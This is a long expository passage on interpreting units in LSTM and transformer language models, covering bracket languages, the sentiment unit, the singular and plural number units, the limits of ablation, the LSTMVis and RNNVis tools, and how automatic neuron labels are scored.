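On Dyck-2, by contrast, the best of Suzgun and colleagues' LSTMs got only 48% of the short strings and 1.5% of the long ones right. Its cells moved in regular patterns on repetitive strings and in complicated ones on nested strings. They interpreted this as a complex counting strategy that fails, and rightly hedged the interpretation with "seems". A researcher who knows the correct memory can recognise a cell that matches it, but when no cell matches, the plot does not rule out any other mechanism.

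An easier task gave similar-looking plots. Suzgun and colleagues trained a four-unit LSTM to supply only the final closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string, and it did so perfectly. They again suspected complex counting, which is more plausible here because the task requires only counting. Just before the final symbol, exactly one bracket is open, so the answer is the bracket type whose counter is at 1.

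The failure on Dyck-2 also depended on how the networks were trained. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, tuned their LSTMs more extensively and reached 99.5% accuracy on strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, accuracy fell to 75.1%, but it was 99.6% when no string was more than ten brackets deep. The earlier plots are therefore a poor guide to what an LSTM does when it handles nesting well. Bhattamishra and colleagues could decode the depth from the cell state without error, but they say the exact mechanism is not entirely clear.

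Even a correct solution might be hard to see in a heat map of a single cell. Hewitt and colleagues show how an LSTM can simulate a stack of limited depth with one unit per bracket type for each level. With two types and a depth of three, the stack is spread across six units, so a map of one cell would show only a fragment, which a reader could easily mistake for noise. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues that examining a transformer's components one at a time is not enough to understand what the network does, even on bracket strings of limited depth.

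### From brackets to ordinary text

So a map can identify a mechanism when the rules leave few candidates and the network is tiny, and both conditions matter. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017) examined a recurrent network on nested arithmetic, where the network has to track whether to add or subtract the next number. Two units changed sharply whenever that sign changed, but the paper says it is not easy to determine from this whether the network computes the sign.

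Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested a similar match in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a 20-unit LSTM to read up to 20 tokens and then output the same number of tokens. Two units followed the count closely. Copying both units' values from one run into another should have transferred the count if those units stored it, but the network behaved as expected in only 40% of trials. Transferring a weighted combination of all 20 units worked in 83%. However, the two units belong to the hidden state. If the swap left the cell state unchanged, the old count could have survived there, and the low score would be weaker evidence against the two units storing the count.

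Recent work on transformers also tests the effect of changing internal states, rather than only inspecting them. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) studied depth in networks trained on Dyck-1 and Shuffle languages. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) then removed the direction that encoded depth. The share of fully correct strings fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh edited only the final states, so the result concerns how the network reads out depth, not how it computes it.

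The bracket languages define what a network must remember but not how it does so, whereas both are known for Lan and colleagues' hand-built counter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes benchmarks made from networks whose workings are known in advance, for example because someone compiled a simple program into the weights. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses exactly correct networks for both Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, so suitable test cases for interpreting heat maps already exist.

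With ordinary text, a researcher usually has neither kind of knowledge. The networks that Karpathy and colleagues mapped had hundreds of cells, and the candidate properties, such as nesting and indentation, tend to occur together. Source code comes closest to the artificial case because its braces must balance and can nest deeply. Prose nests much less deeply. Hewitt and colleagues cite evidence that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep, and quotations seldom nest at all. If the depth never exceeds one, a counter and an on-off switch take the same two values, so their maps are identical.

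## Removing or overwriting the units that a map picks out

To find out whether a network uses the cell that a map picks out, a researcher has to change the cell's value and see whether the output changes. The usual method is ablation, which sets the value to zero. Another is to hold the cell at a chosen value, such as the one it normally takes inside quotations, while the network generates text. A separate test leaves the network unchanged and measures how well a simple classifier can predict some property of the text from that cell alone.

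A heat map might show a cell that turns blue inside quotations. If a classifier can tell speech from narration by the cell's value, the cell carries that information. But Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, warn that information a classifier can recover from a network "may not affect the network's behavior in any way". If ablating the cell makes the network worse at predicting closing quotation marks, the network uses the cell. If the predictions stay good, the network may still use the cell but have other units that carry the same information. So there are three separate questions: whether a unit carries the information, whether the network uses that unit, and whether any other unit carries the same information. Much of the disagreement about the best-known single unit in a recurrent network comes from confusing these questions.

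### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network only to predict the next byte in the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. In English, a byte is nearly always one character. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant whose recurrent weights depend on the current byte. It had a single layer of 4,096 units and took about a month to train on four graphics processors.

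To see what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled reviews and recorded tanh(c) for every unit after the last byte. They then trained a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each unit's value by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. They penalised the weights so that unhelpful ones were pushed to zero. The classifier needed as few as a dozen labelled examples to match some earlier systems, a sign that only a few of the 4,096 units mattered. When they inspected the weights, one unit stood out. Its final values on IMDB movie reviews formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

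With a simple threshold on a single unit in their network, Radford and colleagues classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. They concluded that almost all the network's sentiment information was in that unit. They also published maps of its activation on six reviews, chosen at random from 100 with high contrast. The maps therefore show clear cases, while the 92.30% covers the whole test set.

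Radford and colleagues then held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. The positive samples are full of praise ("Best hammock ever!"). The negative ones mostly complain, though some also contain praise, such as "Great little item". They suggest this reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They don't report a success rate.

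*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (Adelani, Mai and colleagues, 2019) later measured the effect of overwriting the sentiment unit. The study used another implementation of the 4,096-unit network to generate 20,000 reviews per condition from real ones, and a separate classifier to check whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original. On Amazon reviews, overwriting the unit raised the share with matching sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews, the share was 71.0% without overwriting and 70.1% with it. The unit can therefore influence the text, but in this network its influence was modest on Amazon reviews and undetectable on Yelp reviews.

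### The same network without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the trained network that Radford and colleagues had released and fitted new classifiers, some with the sentiment unit left out of the inputs and some with nothing else. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
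|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving the unit out never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and it raised accuracy slightly on the treebank. The bottom row shows that the unit alone came within a point of the full set on IMDB, the dataset Radford and colleagues used for the original comparison, but fell about three points short on the others.

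Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. The sentiment unit's score lay in the lower tail of these classifiers' scores. Each set had only a 2.4% chance of containing the sentiment unit, so its presence cannot explain why most of the sets scored higher.

A hundred arbitrary units can do so well because weak signals add up. Suppose that each of 100 units equals 0.14 times the sentiment (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of one unit gets 56% of reviews right, barely better than chance. One that uses the sign of the sum of all 100 gets 92% right, because the sentiment parts add up while the noise partly cancels. This assumes that the noise in different units is independent, which is unlikely in a real network, but the example shows how a property can be easy to recover from many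 units that would each look meaningless on a map.

In their last experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the treebank. The accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, roughly what it would score by calling everything positive. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra positive words lowered accuracy to 50.30%. The added words hardly affected the accuracy of a classifier that used the average cell state over the whole text, though it was less accurate on unaltered short reviews.

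This result undermines both teams' interpretation of the network more than it undermines the network itself. The tone of the current passage is more useful for predicting the next byte than the verdict of the whole review. Radford and colleagues themselves describe the sentiment unit as an estimate of local sentiment. The final cell state is therefore an estimate made at the last word, and adding another word can change it.

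### Why both results can hold

The figures do not conflict. The sentiment unit and the other 4,095 units carry much of the same information about sentiment, so combining them gains little over using either alone. It is therefore wrong to claim that the other units hold almost no sentiment information.

Neither paper settles how much the network relies on the sentiment unit when it predicts text. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs only after the network had finished reading. While the network was running, the unit still fed into all the others through the recurrent weights, so some of the other units may carry sentiment only because they received it from this one. Checking this would require ablating the unit during the run and measuring how much sentiment the other units still held. The overwriting experiment, which does change the running network, shows that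 the unit can affect the output, but it doesn't show that sentiment affects the output only through that unit.

The idea that sentiment occupies a very small part of a network has held up better than the idea that it occupies one unit. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction captures most of the sentiment signal in a range of large language models, and they confirmed by intervention that the direction affects the output. A direction is a weighted combination of units. A map of one unit would show the whole signal only if all the other weights were zero, which is the special case of a sentiment unit.

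### Two units for singular and plural

Grammar offers a cleaner test than sentiment because each sentence has one right answer. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", a language model has to predict a plural verb even though the nearest noun is singular. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an existing network does this. The network had two layers of 650 LSTM units each and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement. They counted a prediction as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They used 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

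Lakretz and colleagues then ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn and repeated the test. They used the ablations to choose which units to plot, the reverse of the procedure behind the quote cell. Only two units, when ablated, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences. Both were in the second layer, and each mattered for one grammatical number, so they called unit 776 the plural unit and unit 988 the singular unit. The table gives accuracy in per cent; "small" means a drop of less than ten points.

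| Sentence | Intact network | Without plural unit | Without singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | small | small |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | small | small |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | small | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | small |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | small |

Removing the plural unit did not reduce accuracy on singular sentences, as it should have if ablation simply damaged the network. The results also depended on the test sentences. On sentences drawn from real text, removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. A researcher who used only natural sentences could easily have missed the singular unit's role.

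In plots of the two units, the input gate opens at the subject and is nearly shut by the next noun, while the forget gate stays high until the verb. The cell therefore keeps the subject's number past the intervening "car" or "cars". Each unit's output weights also fall into two groups, one for singular verb forms and one for plural.

The number units' gates still need a signal for when to hold a value and when to release it. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict each word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence, and examined the units with the largest weights. The activation of one of these, unit 1150, rises between the subject and its verb and drops straight after that verb, even when another verb comes in between. Unit 1150 has unusually strong positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative weights to their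 input gates. When it is active, it pushes f towards 1 and i towards 0, so the number units hold their values.

The evidence for this syntax unit, 1150, is less direct than the evidence for the number units and comes mainly from its activity and connections. Removing 1150 alone did not consistently bring accuracy to chance. Removing the whole group of syntax units hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size, although one of the five comparisons was only marginally significant.

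### The units that follow the nearest noun

The first row of the table shows that the network still gets "the boy greets" right without either number unit. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units in the second layer that also carry number, but only that of the most recent noun. In "the boys near the car", they switch from plural to singular at "car". They work as a back-up when the subject is the last noun before the verb, but give the wrong answer when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. Removing all ten made the network worse on easy sentences than removing a typical random set of ten.

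This back-up also makes a map harder to read. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range number units were almost always right, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect interference from the short-range units but did not test this. A map of the plural unit on such a sentence would show the subject's number stored correctly, even though the network predicted the wrong verb.

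### Two subjects at once

If long-distance agreement depends on so few units, the network should have trouble when it has to track the number of two subjects at once. Linzen and Baroni give the example "The kid that the parents of our neighbour like is tall." After "neighbour", the network needs the number of "parents" for the next verb and the number of "kid" for the one after that. The long-range units already hold the number of "kid", so only the short-range units are left for "parents", and they now hold the number of "neighbour". The network should therefore fail on the inner verb, even though it is closer to its subject, and succeed on the outer one.

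Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this in Italian. They first checked whether the mechanism existed beyond one English network by studying an existing Italian LSTM of the same size and training 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit stored grammatical number in the same way, though in seven of them one unit held both values, with one sign for singular and the other for plural.

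The prediction about nested sentences came true. When the two subjects differed in number, the network chose the wrong form of the inner verb in more than half of the sentences, because it made the verb agree with the outer subject. It stayed above chance on the outer verb, and also on the inner verb when that verb came directly after its subject, where the short-range units can help. Sixty-one Italian speakers asked to spot incorrect verbs also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed just above chance.

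Lakretz and colleagues used their account of a few units to predict a specific and rather surprising failure in an undamaged network. This is arguably better evidence for the mechanism than the ablations, which show only that a damaged network performs worse. The failure also shows the limits of storing grammatical number in so few cells. Nested agreement needs something like the stack that Dyck-2 requires, and these networks can store only one long-range item.

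### Whether readable units matter more

Sentiment and number are properties that researchers chose to look for, but a network might depend just as much on units that no one can interpret. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked units without asking what they meant. They trained 18 LSTM networks on United Nations documents, 15 to translate from English into five languages and three to reproduce the English. One of their rankings scored each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another network. They reasoned that if separately trained networks develop similar units, those units probably do something useful.

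To test the ranking, they ran the part of the network that reads English as usual, then set some of its 500 top-layer units to zero before the translation began. In an English–Spanish network, erasing the 50 highest-ranked units lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 100, by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the 50 lowest-ranked units lowered the score by only 2 or 3 points.

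Many of the highly ranked units were interpretable. Some tracked position in the sentence, like the line-length cell in the *War and Peace* network. Bau and colleagues also looked for the unit in each translation network that best detected text inside parentheses, quotes or brackets. In 13 of the 15 networks, that unit ranked between 4th and 37th out of 500. In the other two, it ranked 119th and 140th, and these two units were also the poorest detectors.

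So readable units are common among those whose joint removal does the most harm. This does not show that readability makes a unit important, because Bau and colleagues erased units in groups and did not compare readable and unreadable units of the same rank. Their ranking may also be biased towards readable units, since a simple property such as position is likely to appear in much the same form in every network, while a complicated one may be spread over different units each time. The most damaging targets were combinations of units. When Bau and colleagues ranked these combinations, called directions, instead of single units, erasing just five lowered performance by 15 points.

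Research on image networks has produced mixed evidence. Donnelly and Roegiest cite a 2018 paper by Morcos and colleagues as evidence that interpretable units do not necessarily go with better performance. Bau and colleagues mention the same doubts but also cite later experiments in which hiding single units affected how well a network recognized particular kinds of object.

By overwriting one unit, Bau and colleagues turned the past tense into the present in 67% of cases and the present into the past in 49%. With five units, the best success rate was 37% for number (singular or plural) and 21% for grammatical gender. They suggest that number and gender are spread across more units than tense. That would contrast with the sparse number units of the language models, but the tasks differ. A translation network has access to every English word through attention, so it relies less on one cell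 to hold a subject's number until the verb.

### What an ablation can miss

The clearest limit is redundancy. Suppose a network has two identical quote cells, u1 and u2, each 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside. It chooses between a closing and an opening mark with the score 4u1 + 4u2 − 2. Inside a quotation the score is 6, which gives the closing mark a probability of 99.8%. Removing either cell alone lowers the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. Removing both lowers the score to −2 and the probability to 12%. A test that measures only which mark is more likely would show no effect from removing either cell alone and total failure from removing both.

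Removing units one at a time would miss this pair. Testing every pair in a network of 1,300 units would take 844,350 runs, so in their Italian study Lakretz and colleagues removed groups of up to ten units, ordered by how much damage removing each one alone had caused. This is a sensible compromise, but two perfect copies would both rank near the bottom of that ordering. A drop in performance after an ablation is therefore more informative than no change, which may only mean that another unit duplicates the one removed.

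A second difficulty is that changing one unit can affect the rest of the system. A retrained classifier can shift its weights to other units, which Donnelly and Roegiest call learning "around" the missing ones. In a running network the weights stay fixed, but removing a unit can change the values of the others. In the English network that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the plural and singular units inhibit each other, so removing the plural unit also frees the singular unit from that inhibition. Part of the damage could therefore come from the change in the singular unit. Other units might also compensate for a loss and hide it.

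An ablated network may also favor one answer rather than guess evenly. When Lakretz and colleagues removed more units from the Italian networks, accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell to about 10%, because the networks defaulted to the singular. A score near 50% after ablation can therefore reflect both lost information and a preference for one answer, so results for singular and plural subjects need separate columns.

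Finally, zero may not be a neutral value. The toy quote cell has a hidden value of −0.76 in narration and +0.76 in speech, and it passes through zero only if something has gone wrong. Setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never arose in training, rather than the state that represents no quotation. Bad predictions from that state might be poor evidence of what the cell normally does.

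Overwriting can push a unit much further outside its normal range. The hidden state of an LSTM always lies between −1 and 1, but Bau and colleagues set their tense unit to −20 to get the present tense in French and to −50 in Chinese. In a Spanish example, setting a number unit to 0.5 or 1 produced the intended singular but turned the phrase for "the interested parties" into "Gran útil", roughly "great useful". Success at an extreme value shows that the unit's connections favour one output, but not that the network ever produces that output in this way.

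Copying a unit's value from a run on another sentence avoids giving it a value it could never take. Grant and colleagues used this method to test the counting units described earlier. The combination of unit values can still be new, with one unit set for a plural subject while the other 1,299 reflect a singular one. Testing several replacement values, and comparing each result with that of the same change to randomly chosen units, makes it less likely that a finding depends on one unusual state.

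## Tools that survey all units across a corpus

Lakretz and colleagues could test all 1,300 units of their network because they already had a specific question, whether the verb agrees with its subject. Researchers can find new questions by reading activation maps, but they have to read them one cell and one passage at a time. Two interactive tools, LSTMVis and RNNVis, record every unit over a whole corpus and let researchers search the results. LSTMVis searches for phrases that activate the same units as a given phrase. RNNVis measures how much each word changes each unit, then groups related units and words.

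### From heat maps to lines

A heat map of a whole hidden state usually has one row per unit and one column per word. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built one as an early prototype and then gave it up. Such a map scales badly, since a state of 650 units needs 650 rows. It uses hue to show each unit's value, the most important quantity, and they consider hue less effective than position. It also puts units next to each other as if their order mattered. Swapping units 12 and 400 together with their weights would change the picture but not the network's outputs.

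Karpathy and colleagues' coloured text shows a single cell, so the objection about order doesn't apply. The objection to colour still applies, as does a version of the objection about scale, because each additional cell needs another map.

LSTMVis instead draws each unit as a line along the text, and the line's height at each word shows the unit's value. It can plot the hidden state, the cell state or the gates, and Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with. They used heat maps only for secondary information, such as each word's part of speech.

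### How LSTMVis selects and matches

Hundreds of overlapping lines are hard to read, so the user narrows them down by highlighting some words and setting a threshold. A unit counts as "on" if its value is at or above the threshold at every highlighted word. In one example, the highlighted phrase is "a little prince", and raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer units. The user can also require a unit to be off at the word just before or just after the phrase, which excludes units that stay on for the whole sentence.

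The tool then searches the corpus for other ranges of words that switch on similar units. For each candidate range, it collects the units that stay on throughout and counts how many of them are in the user's selection. Candidates that share more units rank higher. If two candidates share the same number, the one with fewer extra units wins, and the length of the range serves as a further tie-break. The user sees the top 50 matches. Suppose the selected units are 3, 8, 21 and 40:

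| Candidate | Units on throughout | Shared | Extra | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 8, 21, 40 and 60 others | 4 | 60 | 1 |
| B | 3, 8, 21 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3, 8, 21, 57 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3, 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Candidate A ranks first although most of its active units are unrelated to the selection, because extra units matter only in a tie. Requiring units to be off on either side of the phrase should reduce this problem.

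The threshold also treats a cell as on only when its value is high. The toy quote cell holds −1 in narration, so it is never on there at any positive threshold. A search can therefore find the cell from a line of speech but not from a line of narration.

### Brackets, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language, where the right answer was known. Its strings consist of brackets nested up to four deep and digits that give the current depth, as in "(1(2))". They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units on these strings, and the lines moved mainly at the brackets. They then selected "(4", the start of a stretch at depth four. Several cells were on there and at nearby places of the same depth, including an empty pair of brackets, which a cell that only detected the digit 4 would have missed. The best matches from the corpus were also depth-four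 stretches of varying length.

For ordinary language, they used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with grammatical annotations. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases with different first words. Selecting "has invited" produced verb phrases.

These matches are suggestive, but a user sees only the 50 best matches for a phrase they chose. Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis", only provide clues for further analysis. So, outside the tool, they computed the set of units that were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the treebank. They then used principal component analysis to plot these sets along the two directions in which the sets varied most. The noun phrases and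 verb phrases formed separate groups.

This check is much stronger than the search because it covers all the annotated phrases, including any that fit badly. It shows that the patterns of active units differ between the two kinds of phrase, but not that any unit represents phrases as such. Noun phrases often contain "the" and verb phrases often contain "has", so units that react to individual words could produce some of the difference. A comparison with the words alone would show how much of the difference they explain.

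Single units were easiest to interpret in music. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some of its units switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when the progression varied in length. In text and biological data, the team rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. The quote cell that made activation maps famous is therefore one of these few exceptions, which fits Karpathy's estimate that about 5% of cells were interpretable.

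Viewing all the units together can also reveal faults that a map of one good cell would not show. A genomics researcher who used LSTMVis on a network that reads DNA noticed that one layer was using very few of its units. But a person can take in only so many lines, and Strobelt and colleagues say that networks with more than 500 units become challenging to analyse as a whole. They tried filtering the units automatically but decided against it because the results lost their direct connection to the data, which made them harder to interpret.

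### RNNVis and the average response to a word

Ming and colleagues argued that the line plot would not scale to hundreds or thousands of units. Their tool, RNNVis, replaces the course of each unit over the text with one number for each pair of a unit and a word. This number, the expected response, is the average change in the unit's value when the network reads that word. For an LSTM, they use the change in the cell state. Suppose that "for" occurs three times in a corpus:

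| Occurrence | Value before "for" | Value after "for" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The unit's expected response to "for" is (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3) / 3 = +0.2. RNNVis describes a unit by the words with the largest expected responses, whether positive or negative.

A network with 600 units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has six million of these numbers. To summarise them, Ming and colleagues use co-clustering, which groups the units and the words at the same time. If units 1 and 3 respond strongly to "for" and "with", and units 2 and 4 to "would" and "could", co-clustering groups each pair of units with the words it responds to. RNNVis draws each group of units as a block of small squares and links it to a word cloud. The user chooses the number of groups, and the tool can handle about 2,000 units in up to 20 groups.

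In an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, trained on the Penn Treebank, the ten groups reflected a good deal of grammar. "With", "for", "by" and "as" fell into one word cloud, and "would", "could", "should" and "will" into another. A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns, though many of these words play a similar role before a noun. The network learned these similarities only from predicting the next word. Cells 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

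Ming and colleagues then compared a plain recurrent network with an LSTM, each with 600 units per layer. The plain network responded much more strongly to most words. They suggest that the LSTM's smaller updates help it retain information for longer, which would fit the role of the forget gate. The comparison is rough because it compares changes in the plain network's hidden state with changes in the LSTM's cell state, and the two may have different scales.

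The most practical result came from a GRU with 50 units, trained to classify 20,000 short Yelp reviews as positive or negative. With two groups, RNNVis separated words such as "love" and "awesome" from words such as "never" and "not". But "bad" and "worst" were missing from the negative cloud, although they occurred in the reviews, so an expert on the team checked the training data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, both words appeared, and accuracy on the test set rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. Ming and colleagues don't say whether balancing also changed the test set, so a different test set may explain part of the gain. Counting the labels would also have revealed the imbalance, but the team seems not to have considered this before seeing the word clouds.

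### What the average hides

Averaging can hide the character a cell responds to. The toy quote cell changes by +2 at an opening quotation mark and by −2 at a closing one. With straight marks, RNNVis averages these changes into an expected response of about 0, so the quotation mark would not appear among the characters that describe the cell, even though it is the only character that changes it. With curly marks, the opening and closing marks are different characters, so their expected responses would be +2 and −2.

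The expected response would also misrepresent the plural unit that Lakretz and colleagues found, though less severely. The unit's input gate is nearly shut after the subject, so "cars" changes the unit a lot as the subject of a sentence and hardly at all as a later noun. Averaging over both roles would make the unit appear to respond weakly to plural nouns. The average also wouldn't show how long the unit holds the value, because the expected response measures changes and a held value doesn't change.

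Ming and colleagues give a real example of the effect of context by comparing "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with "The staff is not helpful, though I love the food". At "though", the units associated with negative words changed much more in the first sentence, where the tone was about to turn negative, than in the second. A single average for "though" would merge these two responses. RNNVis partly addresses this problem, since it can also show the responses within one sentence and the spread of a word's responses over the corpus. A user who looked up the quotation mark in RNNVis would see two clusters far from zero. But the co-clustering uses only the averages, so the overview would not show that the quotation mark needs a closer look.

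### Why the strongest examples mislead

RNNVis describes a unit by the words with the largest average responses, and LSTMVis shows only the best matches. Later researchers often take the ten or twenty passages where a unit is most active and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can mislead. In BERT, a transformer, a neuron can seem to track one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex, and its pattern of activity can differ from one dataset to another.

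The same illusion arises with weighted combinations of neurons. A researcher therefore cannot avoid it simply by studying directions instead of single units.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the narrowness of common corpora. If similar sentences lie close together in that space, the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble each other. Suppose a unit responds to both legal citations and recipes. Its ten strongest passages will all be citations in a collection of court judgments and recipes in a cookbook. Either list alone looks like clear evidence that the unit responds to a single concept.

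Some researchers recommend testing a unit on several datasets, because a single dataset can be narrow. *War and Peace*, the Linux source code and a collection of newspaper articles each contain mostly one kind of text. But this is hard to do for a network trained on one novel, since other kinds of text may put the network in states it never reached in training.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that studying neurons that promote one particular next word and drawing examples from a mixed corpus both make the illusion less likely. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

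### Scoring a unit's label

A better test uses the label to predict when the unit will be active, then checks those predictions on passages where the unit is active and passages where it isn't. Recall is the share of the unit's active positions that fit the label, and precision is the share of positions fitting the label at which the unit is active.

Suppose a novel is 100,000 characters long, with 30,000 of them in speech. A quote cell is on for 20,000 characters, of which 19,000 are in speech, including all 10,000 in the first lines of speeches. The table scores three possible labels for the cell. The last column, intersection over union, is the number of characters where the label fits and the cell is on, divided by the number where the label fits, the cell is on, or both.

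| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Speech | 95% | 63% | 61% |
| First line of a speech | 50% | 100% | 50% |

"Speech" scores highest on the combined measure of precision and recall. "Any text" has perfect recall but gives no information about the cell, while "first line of a speech" misses half of the cell's activity despite its perfect precision. But the cell is off during more than a third of all speech, perhaps in the later paragraphs of long speeches. A reader who looked only at the cell's strongest examples would probably see only dialogue and miss these gaps.

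Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that showing people a unit's strongest examples and asking whether the label fits measures only recall. They tested 18 measures by damaging good labels in two ways. They either removed half of the places where a label applied, which made it too narrow, or doubled the number of places by adding random ones, which made it too broad. A sound measure should give the damaged label a lower score. Recall never fell when places were added. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

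### Automatic labels and their scores

Large networks have too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers now use language models to write and score the labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the method that OpenAI introduced in 2023. GPT-4 writes a label for a neuron from five excerpts that strongly activate it. It then uses only the label to predict the neuron's activity, on a scale from 0 to 10, at each token (a word or part of a word) in other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

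A high score on this test did not guarantee a good label. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8, which put them among the best 0.6%. They used sentences that should activate the neuron if the label was right and sentences that did activate it. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active at "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not at "Thursday". When the researchers changed neurons' values, they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied.

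The high scores came from easy test texts, five excerpts with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the error only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of finding the error is about 0.5%. Oikarinen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own tests, in which correlation almost always detected overly broad labels when they sampled texts at random, but only 60% of the time when half of the texts had top activations.

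Rare features create a similar problem for other scores. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studied features extracted by a crosscoder, a network trained to re-express another network's activity. A language model used each feature's label to judge which texts would activate the feature. On average, it correctly identified at least 88% of the texts that did and at least 88% of those that didn't. Those rates are good, but if a feature is active in 1% of texts and both rates are exactly 88%, only about 7% of the texts the model judges to fit its label will activate it.

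The test items can also reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects such labels. In the test, a language model receives a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the label. Neuronpedia had cropped the positive examples around the point of strongest activity, so the peak was at the centre in 91% of them. Answering yes whenever the central token was marked, regardless of the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on positive and negative examples.

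Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule that used only the number of marks, not their exact positions, still reached 0.969. The language models did not necessarily use the shortcut, since they rarely followed the central mark in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But because the shortcut exists, a score of 0.838 on these items is weak evidence that a label is good. Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best rule that ignores the label. On passages cut at random points, which removes the clue from position, an open language model's predictions had a correlation of 0.194 with the actual activity when the labels were right and 0.019 when they were shuffled. The labels therefore carried some information, though much less than the scores on the cropped examples suggest.

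*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in scores comes from how a team sets up the test, so comparing labels across studies is risky. A high score also doesn't show that a unit has only one meaning. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model whose label scored 0.93, although the neuron responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

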